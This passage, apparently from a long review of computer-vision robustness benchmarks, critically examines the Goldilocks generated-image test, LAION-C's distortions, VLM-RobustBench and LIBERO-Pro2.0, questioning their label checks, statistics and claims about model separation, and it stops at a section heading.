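Sivakumar and colleagues start from a class name and generate the whole picture instead of editing a photograph. They call their target the "Goldilocks Zone", between tiny changes to pixels and large changes of style. For a picture of a dragonfly, the method works as follows:

1. Start with the caption "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. Ask a language model, GPT-6 Luna, for ten variants. Each adds another thing to the scene, changes how the dragonfly looks, or changes the setting. The caption must keep the word "dragonfly" and must not turn the photograph into a drawing.
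3. Discard captions with a perplexity of 80 or more.
4. Generate one image from each remaining caption with SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion.
5. Discard images in which OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts class names as text, does not find a dragonfly.
6. Run a surrogate model on the rest and select the image with the highest loss, meaning the one for which the surrogate gives the correct class the lowest probability.
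7. Start again from that image's caption, keeping everything already added.

The team repeats this for three rounds, which it calls depths. In the paper's example, the dragonfly first gets "a blurred pond background", then "tiny orbiting planets", and finally a porcelain teacup to perch on.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a caption of n word pieces w₁ to wₙ, it is

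PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 80 means that, on average, each piece was as hard to predict as a choice among 80 equally likely ones. The team uses perplexity as a stand-in for plausibility, but it more closely measures how fluent the wording is. A fluent caption can describe something impossible, as in the orbiting planets example. Replacing the language model that calculates perplexity with either of two others changed average accuracy by less than one point at every depth.

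The main classification experiments use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and cover ImageNet and four datasets of food, cars, scenes and textures. The visual question answering experiments use Gemma-4 12B, a vision-language model, as the surrogate, and the answers are open-ended. The team kept only questions whose answer is a physical object, because the detector has to find it, and excluded questions about colours, counts and positions.

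### How far accuracy fell

The paper reports an average drop of about 45% for classification and about 23% for question answering. The drop grows with each edit. Four ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50, averaged 77.0% accuracy at depth 1, 49.5% at depth 2 and 24.0% at depth 3.

Using generated images does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy. On images made from the plain caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name, accuracy fell by no more than 1% compared with real photographs, and sometimes it rose. Average scores on images from two other generators were 21.8% and 21.3% at depth 3, close to the 24.0% on SDXL's images. Training against adversarial changes, or with methods that help on ImageNet-C, did not significantly improve scores.

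The results also do not depend on one surrogate, since accuracy fell when the team repeated the search with each of five others, including fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2. Some added elements were hard for all six surrogates. For 569 images, a variant with a hot-air balloon was the hardest for every surrogate. Three CLIP-style models not used as surrogates were 11.9 points less accurate on these variants than on other variants of the same images. The difference was 9.4 points for telephone booths and 2.2 for rooms. This comparison is better evidence of transfer than an overall drop in accuracy, because it uses images at the same depth.

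But a balloon may make a picture hard simply because "balloon" is itself an ImageNet class. A model that answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon is marked wrong, even though the picture contains a balloon. In a smaller experiment based on 268 photographs, adding something else to the scene lowered accuracy more than changing the object's appearance or setting, and almost as much as using all three kinds of edit. At depth 3, a picture may contain several additions, and scoring with a single label assumes that the original object is still the main one.

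The team collected the data needed to check this by asking people whether each picture showed the labelled object, the model's prediction, both or neither. But the paper reports only how well their answers agreed with the detector, not how often the model's "wrong" answer was also in the picture.

### Lower scores than ImageNet-A and diffusion ImageNet-D

Sivakumar and colleagues compare their images with existing test sets, using the same classes each time. The figures are average accuracies in percent.

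| Existing test set | Accuracy on it | Goldilocks images of the same classes, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Diffusion ImageNet-D | 19.7 | 11.8 |

Each round adds difficulty, so whether the generated test set ends up harder than a fixed one depends partly on how many rounds are run. It matters more whether the test separates the models, which an average score doesn't show. The paper plots the scores of individual models, but it argues from how far they fall, not from whether rankings change or close models move apart.

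The depths could be useful for that purpose. An average score of 12% may be near the floor for weaker models, while depth 2, with an average of around 50%, leaves room for models to score higher or lower. Someone comparing strong models could choose the depth at which their scores differ most relative to sampling error, instead of the one with the lowest average.

The exact averages are also uncertain. A second experiment, apparently with the same generator, perplexity model and four classifiers, gives 31.6% at depth 3 instead of 24.0%, perhaps because it used different images. That difference is larger than the 4.5-point gap with ImageNet-A. It is also unclear which images the scores cover, because the algorithm selects one image per source photograph at each depth, but the published ImageNet set has five or six.

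LANCE is a closer comparison because it is also automatic. The team ran it on the same source images and kept the edits with the highest surrogate loss. From depth 1 onward, Goldilocks images were harder than LANCE's on most of the datasets, so selection alone does not explain the difference. Three rounds of Goldilocks took 1.7 minutes of processor time per image, compared with 19.4 minutes for LANCE's single round.

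### Whether a detector can vouch for the labels

In diffusion ImageNet-D, people reviewed the images after selection. In the Goldilocks method, the detector's approval comes before selection, and no person reviews the final set. The team tested the detector by asking seven people to judge 699 images generated without it:

- The people and the detector agreed on 521 images.
- The detector rejected 99 images in which people saw the object.
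- It accepted 79 images in which they did not.

The paper concludes from a figure of 84% that the detector is a suitable substitute for human checks. The main text calls this figure recall, the share of valid images that the detector accepted, but the supplement calls it precision, the share of accepted images that were valid. Only precision fits well, because a recall of 84% would mean that the detector correctly rejected almost none of the images without the object. At 84% precision, the detector accepted about 494 images, of which 79 (16%) did not show the object. If the figure were recall, 13% of the accepted images would not show it.

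Selection could raise that share considerably. An image without a dragonfly is likely to give a surrogate a high loss for "dragonfly", so choosing the image with the highest loss will tend to pick it. Suppose each accepted image has a 16% chance of lacking its object and the surrogate selects from five. At least one of the five would lack the object 58% of the time (1 − 0.84⁵), and if such an image always had the highest loss, 58% of the selected images would have wrong labels. The true share should be lower, because bad images probably cluster in certain classes and captions, and because a valid image can also have the highest loss. The paper does not say whether the 699 images had already gone through selection. If they had, the 16% would need no adjustment.

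Even the smaller figure narrows the gap with ImageNet-A. If 16% of the Goldilocks images don't contain the labeled object and models always get those wrong, accuracy on the valid images is about 26.9% instead of 22.6%. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 6% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, and the same correction raises its accuracy from 27.1% to about 28.8%. The gap shrinks from 4.5 points to about 2. On the classes of diffusion ImageNet-D, Goldilocks images would still be harder, at about 14.0% against 19.7%. Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain an average as low as 24%, since even the extreme case above leaves 42% of the images valid.

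The detector also rejected 99 valid images. An object that is small, partly hidden or made of an odd material is hard for a detector as well as for a classifier, so the check may remove some of the best test images. GenEval, a benchmark for image generators that uses a detector to check whether a picture matches its prompt, has the same weakness. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval's detector often misses clearly visible objects, in photographs as well as generated images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 of them met the requirements.

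These errors do not cancel out, because false rejections remove valid images that are hard to recognise, while false acceptances let in images without the object, which a search for high loss is then more likely to select. A stronger detector would reduce both errors, but people would still need to review a sample of the selected images to estimate how many labels are wrong.

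## LAION-C: distortions invented for models trained on the web

LAION-C is a set of ImageNet photographs damaged in ways that seldom occur online, for example by pasting hundreds of small patches from other pictures over the object. Li and colleagues released it in 2025 as an alternative to ImageNet-C for web-trained models. Noise, blur and heavy compression were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but they are common on the web, so a web-trained model may score well on ImageNet-C just because it trained on similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found the same problem with drawings and paintings.

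LAION-C is harder than ImageNet-C and separates some models that tie on clean photographs. But the evidence that its distortions are new to web-trained models is incomplete, and the published figure probably overstates how well the benchmark separates models.

### Six distortions at five intensities

LAION-C starts from 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as dog, boat, chair and tool. Li and colleagues used broad classes because they also wanted to test people, who cannot easily choose among hundreds of labels. They removed photographs that showed objects from two of the classes or that required specific cultural knowledge. Applying six distortions at five intensities to each photograph gives 131,040 images.

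| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and pulls the colour channels apart | 4 blocks to 20, with larger shifts |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured line segments | 224 columns of lines to 60 |
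| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with squares, circles, stars and other figures | 150 shapes to 1,000 |
| Stickers | Pastes on patches, 16 pixels wide, from other photographs | 100 patches to 1,200 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate cells of a grid | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

(The paper also describes the Mosaic numbers as tiles per side, but then the strongest setting would give the finest and easiest mosaic.)

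Each distortion tests an ability that a robust recogniser should have. Mosaic and Stickers add misleading local detail, so a model has to consider the whole picture. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy texture. Geometric Shapes requires the model to recognise a partly hidden object, and the checkerboard requires it to adjust to local lighting.

At the lowest intensity, accuracy is nearly perfect. The team set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a ViT-B model scored at chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. They also chose the six distortions from a larger pool after seeing that models handled the simpler ones well. Some of the benchmark's difficulty therefore comes from selection, as in ImageNet-A, although here the team selected distortions instead of individual photographs.

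### Three kinds of evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar

Li and colleagues first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found similar pictures for all four families of corruption. The search shows that such pictures exist but not how common they are. The team reports no similar search for its own distortions, and at least one has a counterpart online, since a public program for making glitchy images inspired the code for Glitched.

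They then compared the difficulty of LAION-C with that of a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Average accuracy stayed close to or above 60% on ImageNet-C but was much lower on LAION-C. They reason that if the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second is probably further from the models' training data.

This argument may be circular, because it uses low scores as evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar and then as evidence that models fail on unfamiliar distortions. An image can also be hard to classify because the distortion has removed the object. The team tuned the strongest levels to bring accuracy down to chance, and the average person in their experiment scored only 47.0%.

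A later result weakens the argument further. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet instead of web data. It scored 49.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and 16.2% on LAION-C at the middle intensity. LAION-C was far harder even for this model, which had no web-scale exposure to ImageNet-C's corruptions, so such exposure cannot be the only reason LAION-C is harder. Web training does not guarantee a high score on ImageNet-C either, since CLIP ViT-B/16 scored about 25% before adaptation.

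The third piece of evidence is the Fréchet distance, which summarises each set of images by the mean and spread of its features in a neural network and measures how far apart the two summaries are:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Using features from a CLIP ViT-B, Li and colleagues measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

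This measure avoids the circularity because it does not depend on accuracy. But the team gives no distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, which already differ from typical web images. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) supports the long-held view that ImageNet's images are stereotypical and overly simple. An unknown part of both distances therefore comes from the photographs' content rather than the distortions.

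The distance also compares whole collections, so it can miss a small group of relevant images. If one LAION-400M image in a thousand were a mosaic or a glitched picture, the collection's average features would barely change, but a model would still have 400,000 examples to learn from.

### Whether enough of the picture survives

To check that the distorted images could still be classified, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. The model had already trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

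| Distortion | All levels, before | All levels, after | Strongest level, before | Strongest level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 6.3 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 8.1 | 14.3 |

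Most of the images clearly contain enough information to identify the class. The exception is Stickers at high intensity. The 1,200 patches together have six times the area of the photograph, and even a model trained on this distortion classified only 14.3% of the images correctly.

The fine-tuned model's average of 87.7% roughly indicates the benchmark's ceiling. The team treats it as a limit that ordinary models should not be expected to reach, but says more careful fine-tuning might do better. The best score without such training was 67.5%, so the benchmark was not saturated in 2025.

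As the team acknowledges, a model that scores high after fine-tuning may have learned to use traces of the background or other cues that people ignore, rather than to recognize the object. The experiment still shows that the labels can be recovered from the distorted images, so the task is not impossible.

Fine-tuning also gives better evidence of unfamiliarity than a low score does. It raised accuracy on the strongest Vertical Lines distortion from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the images still contained the information needed to classify them, but the model had not learned to use it. To show that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, the team would have had to fine-tune the same model on ImageNet-C's corruptions and find a smaller gain.

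The published accuracies for two distortions are inconsistent. Before fine-tuning, the level-by-level accuracies average 12.3% for Geometric Shapes and 45.4% for Stickers, but the table has 64.4% and 24.6%. Using the level-by-level averages would lower the model's overall score from 57.3% to 52.0%, so small differences between models on this benchmark should be treated with caution.

### The 27% spread

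Li and colleagues say that LAION-C separates models better than other tests do. For nine models pre-trained on two billion LAION images, they report a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other OOD test sets. But they evaluated the models "across all intensity levels if applicable", and most of the other sets have no intensity levels.

The published scores suggest that the calculation pools scores from different levels, which would mean it measures the range of difficulty as well as the differences between models. ViT-H's accuracies on the 30 combinations of distortion and level have a standard deviation of about 33 points, so one model's scores alone vary more than the reported spread. The paper lists average scores for four LAION-trained models, and the standard deviation of those averages is about 10 points. That is no larger than the figure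 for the other test sets, though four models are too few to be conclusive.

Individual scores are more informative.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, large | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| EVA, giant | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H, pre-trained on LAION | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, pre-trained on LAION | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32, pre-trained on LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 |
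| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | – | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 50.2 |

The two ViT-B models are practically tied on clean photographs but 10.7 points apart on LAION-C. Even if the 30 versions of each photograph carried no more information than one, the standard error of that gap would be only about one point. ViT-B/16 leads on five of the six distortions and trails by 1.6 points on Stickers. It divides images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does, so its advantage may come from finer detail rather than from its training data.

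The top two models, both EVA, average within 0.7 points of each other, too close to separate them, but they differ more on individual distortions. The giant model leads by 12.8 points on Stickers, while EVA-02 leads by 7.4 points on Glitched. The 2.5-point gap between ViT-H and ConvNeXt-XXL is smaller than the unexplained discrepancy in ViT-H's own results.

LAION-C and ImageNet-C rank models similarly, but the tests are not interchangeable. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the team measured a Kendall's τ of 0.66 between the two rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two tests rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Without ties, 0.66 means that the tests agree on 83% of pairs and disagree on 17%. Some of the disagreements may be between models too close to rank reliably.

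### Separating adaptation methods in 2026

Test-time adaptation is the clearest case where LAION-C revealed something that ImageNet-C missed. Yang and colleagues used several methods to adapt the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 as it moved from one distortion to the next. They used ImageNet-C at its highest severity and LAION-C at level 3, because LAION-C's stronger levels were too difficult. The table gives accuracy in percent.

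| Method | ImageNet-C | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8 | 16.2 |
| Tent (entropy minimisation) | 58.1 | 0.8 |
| OSTTA (ignores images on which adaptation lowers confidence) | 58.2 | 16.9 |
| EATA (skips redundant and unreliable images) | 59.9 | 23.4 |
| DPCore (keeps a store of learned prompts) | 61.7 | 24.5 |
| DOCO | 60.6 | 26.3 |

Tent and OSTTA are tied on ImageNet-C, but on LAION-C Tent's accuracy fell to almost zero while OSTTA's stayed slightly above the unadapted model's. Someone choosing between them by ImageNet-C score could not have predicted this. The unadapted model's low accuracy on LAION-C is a likely cause of Tent's failure, as it was on the Quickdraw doodles.

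Yang and colleagues propose DOCO, which leaves the network unchanged and learns eight extra input vectors, called prompts. It adjusts the prompts until the mean and spread of the test images' features match those of 300 training photographs. A second loss limits how much the similarities between images change, so that the features of a batch containing only cats and dogs are not spread out to match all of ImageNet.

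These scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Random guessing among 16 classes would give 6.25% accuracy, so Tent's accuracy of 0.8% implies that the models had many more classes to choose from.

### Nineteen people against the best models

Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each remaining participant sat in a dark cabin, saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. After two practice blocks with clean images and other kinds of distortion, each person classified 600 images, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400 trials. The table gives percent accuracy across all intensities.

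| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best model was far ahead of the best person on the last three distortions. On the first three they were close, with people ahead on Mosaic and, very slightly, on Glitched. People also beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines. The abstract's phrase "matching or outperforming" is therefore fair overall, though not for every distortion and level.

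The best person's score is less certain than the best model's. Only about six people saw each distortion, and one person's score over 300 images has a standard error of nearly three points. The highest of six such scores also tends to come from someone who was a little lucky. The gaps on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines are too small to show whether the person or the model is better, while the other three gaps are much too large to be due to chance.

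"Best person" and "best model" also combine results from different people and different models. However, EVA-02 alone beat the average person on all six distortions, which supports much the same conclusion. People had little time to look at each image, but they saw the same distortion 300 times and could get used to it, while the models' weights stayed fixed.

The team suspects that models owe some of their lead to using the background. When Stickers cover nearly all of an object, a model may still infer a boat from a strip of water at the edge. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to err by naming something shown on the stickers and ignoring the picture beneath.

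### Error consistency

A person and a model can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for such comparisons, measures whether two observers tend to be right and wrong on the same ones. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

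Here p₁ and p₂ are the two observers' accuracies, p_o is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each classify 60 of 100 images correctly. By chance they would agree on 52. If they agree on 72, κ is about 0.4, and on the other 28 images one is right and the other wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein et al., 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to reach their level of agreement, if the remaining responses were independent.

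Li and colleagues report values from 0 to 0.4 between models and people on LAION-C, although their graph's caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. Accuracy alone could not support that conclusion, because it doesn't show which images a model gets wrong.

To interpret a κ of 0.4, we need to know how consistent people are with each other. Geirhos and colleagues measured this on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a ResNet-50 and a person. The LAION-C experiment collected one human response per image, so it can't measure agreement between people. If people agree as weakly on LAION-C as they did on those pictures, a model with a κ of 0.4 would be as consistent with a person as another person is.

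Differences in accuracy also limit κ. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best model scored 98.6% and the average person 53.1%. Even if the model failed only on images that the person also got wrong, κ would be about 0.03. A low κ there reflects the model's much higher accuracy and is almost no evidence about strategy.

Pooling easy and hard images has the opposite effect. The team compared each model with a single list of all the human responses, apparently covering every intensity. Two hypothetical observers could both have ViT-H's average accuracy at each of the five levels, from 82% down to 25%, but make unrelated mistakes within each level. Their κ over all levels together would still be about 0.18, because both would do well on lightly damaged images and badly on heavily damaged ones. This may explain part of the reported consistency.

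Klein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LAION-C, note that the LAION-C paper gives no confidence intervals for error consistency. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed an older comparison of 52 models on distorted images, the gap between models and people remained, but they could not reliably distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking.

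Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, avoided two of these problems by grouping distortions according to how hard people find them. They used that same older dataset, in which several people saw each condition. For each distortion and level they computed

Δ = (mean logit accuracy when distorted − mean logit accuracy when undistorted) / s

where s is the standard deviation between people on undistorted images. They left out conditions in which people were at chance, since nobody's mistakes are informative there, and divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people. No model came close to the human level. Convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers on moderately difficult images, and the order reversed on very difficult ones. This supports the view that models and people still recognise objects differently,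 but it also means that a pooled ranking depends on how many images of each difficulty a test contains.

### The case for damage that nobody will meet

One objection to LAION-C is that some of its distortions, such as covering the image with a thousand coloured shapes, don't occur in real photographs. ImageNet-C's fog and sensor noise do. A buyer of a driving system needs to know whether it works in fog, even if its training data included foggy pictures, so replacing fog with an unrealistic distortion makes the test worse for that purpose.

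Li and colleagues reply that they are instead testing how models handle inputs that nobody foresaw, which deployed models will encounter. The only way to estimate this is to test models on something new. Web-scale datasets probably already contain every realistic kind of damage, so new distortions have to be artificial.

Using LAION-C's strange distortions to test generalisation assumes that models that handle them well will also handle unexpected conditions in real use. Li and colleagues did not test this assumption. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred poorly to natural ones, so the assumption needs evidence, such as a correlation between LAION-C scores and accuracy on unusual photographs from deployed cameras.

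The distortions will also not stay novel. The images and evaluation code are public, and although the team asks others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, fine-tuning showed how quickly training on the distortions raises the score. A scale based on human difficulty, like the one Xu and colleagues built, would not become outdated in this way. But it could not distinguish a model that generalises from one that has trained on the distortions, which is the problem LAION-C was meant to solve.

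## Altered versions of question-answering and robot benchmarks

In 2026, researchers applied ImageNet-C's method of altering an established test in controlled ways to two newer kinds of system. VLM-RobustBench alters the pictures in question-answering tests for vision-language models. LIBERO-Pro2.0 alters simulated robot tasks to test policies, the programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Models rank in almost the same order on the altered question-answering tests as on the originals. The altered robot tasks separate policies that were nearly tied on the original tasks, although a few of the shifts account for much of the difference.

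### VLM-RobustBench: two question sets and 133 alterations

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses about a fifth of the questions from each of two multiple-choice tests and alters only the images. It takes 869 questions from MMBench, which covers perception and everyday reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten answer options.

Of the 49 alterations, 42 have three severity levels, compared with five in ImageNet-C, and 7, such as mirroring, are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The alterations include most of ImageNet-C's corruptions as well as rotation, masking and watermarks. The main comparison covers nine models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

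Each model answers with a letter, and the share of correct answers replaces top-1 accuracy. The table gives the nine models' average drop in percentage points.

| Alteration | Severity | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the picture) | High | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion | High | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Turning upside down | On/off | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverting colours | On/off | 10.1 | 1.4 |
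| Frosted-glass blur | Low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirroring | On/off | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | On/off | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Automatic contrast | On/off | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The largest single drop was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B with upsampling. Heavy JPEG compression, which visibly degrades a picture, lowered MMBench scores by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models.

### Whether the severe changes did the damage

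Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This holds across different types of alteration, since mild frosted glass lowered scores far more than heavy compression. Within a type, however, more severe alterations were usually harder. On MMBench, scores fell by more than 10 points in 2 of the 378 combinations of model and low-severity alteration, compared with 9 at medium severity and 38 at high.

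Score drops did not increase steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these cases are probably noise. Most mild alterations lowered scores by a point or less, and three equally harmless severity settings would be out of order by chance five times in six, assuming no ties.

The severity labels are also uncertain, because they come from program settings rather than people's judgements. For the Qwen3-VL models, frosted glass lowered scores by 7.0 points at low severity and 4.1 at high. This corruption moves nearby pixels around and blurs the picture, and the only setting listed is the strength of the blur. A stronger blur may smooth over the displaced pixels, which would make the "low" version more damaging.

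The drop under upsampling is harder to explain. The team attributes it to resizing artefacts, but enlarging a picture sixfold in each dimension should not remove anything from it. If the program then crops the result to the original size, only a thirty-sixth of the picture remains, and the drop reflects missing content.

Some alterations can change the correct answer. Mirroring a picture moves an object on the left to the right, and inverting the colours turns a white car black. The questions and answer key stay the same, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly can lose marks. ImageNet's classes mostly avoid this problem, because mirroring a picture of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

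### Model rankings barely changed

The team also calculates a mean corruption error (mCE), using the least accurate model as the baseline instead of AlexNet. For MMBench, that model is Gemma-3-12B. If the alterations increased every model's errors by the same proportion, a model's mCE would equal its error on the original benchmark divided by Gemma's. The third column, calculated for this reference, shows this predicted mCE.

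| Model | Original MMBench accuracy (%) | Predicted mCE | Published mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 63 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 67 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 74 | 81.2 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 78 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 79 | 77.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 79 | 78.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 91 | 92.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100 | 100.0 |

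The mCE mostly tracks the original score, much as it did between AlexNet and ResNet-50. The only clear change in rank is InternVL3.5-8B's fall from third to sixth. The models that overtake it all scored within 0.7 points of it on the original questions, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.1 points, so neither ranking of these models is reliable.

InternVL3.5-14B ranks first on both the original and altered versions of MMMU-Pro, while Gemma falls from sixth to last. The test used fewer than 532 questions, because accuracies such as 31.5% and 33.0% are impossible with that total. All nine published accuracies fit a total of 324, which would give each score a standard error of about 2.6 points, more than Gemma's lead on the original version over the models that overtook it.

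Individual alterations separate some models much better than the average across alterations does. InternVL3.5-8B leads both Molmo2 models on the original MMBench pictures, but with heavy shot noise it scores 75.4%, while the two Molmo2 models average 82.8%. The gap is nearly four standard errors, though it is one of the larger gaps among many possible comparisons.

### Answers guessed from the text

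A model may answer a question correctly without using the picture, in which case altering the picture cannot lower its score. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) was a response to this problem. It reports that models given only text could answer some questions in its predecessor, MMMU, because the picture was irrelevant or the answer options gave clues. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test, describes similar cases among 60 questions that GPT-5-Mini answered correctly without the picture. In some, the text contained the decisive facts, and in others the model could eliminate the wrong options.

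Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model without pictures and defined two further measures:

- visual gain = accuracy with the original picture − accuracy without it
- relative corruption error = 100 × drop in accuracy / visual gain

Without pictures, the nine models scored 38% to 45% on MMBench and 20% to 27% on MMMU-Pro, where random guessing would give 10%. Adding the pictures raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro are therefore poor evidence of robustness. For example, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B had higher original accuracy on MMMU-Pro than the version that answers directly (50.0% compared with 35.2%), but its largest drop was also bigger (23.1 points compared with 9.0).

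Relative corruption error corrects for this but becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Upsampling lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 7.4 points, slightly more than its visual gain of 7.1 points. The relative error is therefore above 100%, which the paper takes to indicate a "truly adversarial" corruption. With 324 questions, however, the model lost 24 correct answers to upsampling and gained 23 from seeing the pictures, a difference of one question.

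A correct answer without the picture can also be luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions with the images removed. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but with five independent random guessers the figure would have been 70%. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions other than yes/no ones, and at least one model was right on 17.5% of those. Correct answers to these questions are much clearer evidence that the text alone contains the answer.

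### How the original LIBERO tasks became too easy

*LIBERO* (2023) introduced a set of simulated tasks for studying how robots apply what they learn in one task to others. Researchers now mainly use 40 of them to compare policies. In each task, a robot arm receives an instruction such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and a program checks whether it finishes in time. These 40 tasks form four suites of ten, which emphasise positions, objects, goals and longer sequences of actions respectively.

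Robot benchmarks replace top-1 accuracy with the success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completes the task. By 2025 it was close to 100%. Six of the ten policies that Fei, Wang and colleagues list in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) scored between 94% and 98%.

These scores came from test tasks almost identical to the training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instructions, objects and scenery were the same, and only the objects' starting positions differed slightly. When they removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for where the object usually was. Replacing the instruction with meaningless letters changed the arm's movements very little.

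Fei and colleagues tested a robot policy without its instruction, much like testing a question-answering model without the picture. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used policy, a blank instruction, its success stayed about the same on the object suite but fell significantly on the suite of longer tasks.

### LIBERO-Pro2.0: shifts before and during the task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) keeps the original goals and success checks but adds changes along six dimensions: 22 static shifts, set up before the robot starts, and 20 runtime interventions, which happen while it acts.

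| Dimension | Static shifts | Runtime interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 8, such as a target in a new position | 6, such as a target that moves as the arm approaches |
| Environment | 7, such as a similar-looking distractor | 3, such as a change in lighting |
| Observation | 3, such as a different camera angle | 4, such as frozen video frames |
| Execution | 1, a change in control timing | 3, such as repeated commands |
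| Robot | 2, such as a new starting pose | 3, such as a dropped object |
| Language | 1, a reworded instruction | 1, an instruction restated during the task |

Of the 17 policies, 12 are vision-language-action models, which produce movements from images and text. Another 3 are world-action models, which also use predictions of how the scene will change, and the other 2 are policies designed for robustness. The main comparison uses eight tasks, two from each suite. Most published success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 30 runs of each task under each shift.

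For policy m under shift c, the success rate is

SR(m, c) = average over tasks t of (successful runs of t / all runs of t)

Many runs make this average precise for the eight tasks, but they do not show how well it would hold for other tasks.

### Policies with similar scores came apart

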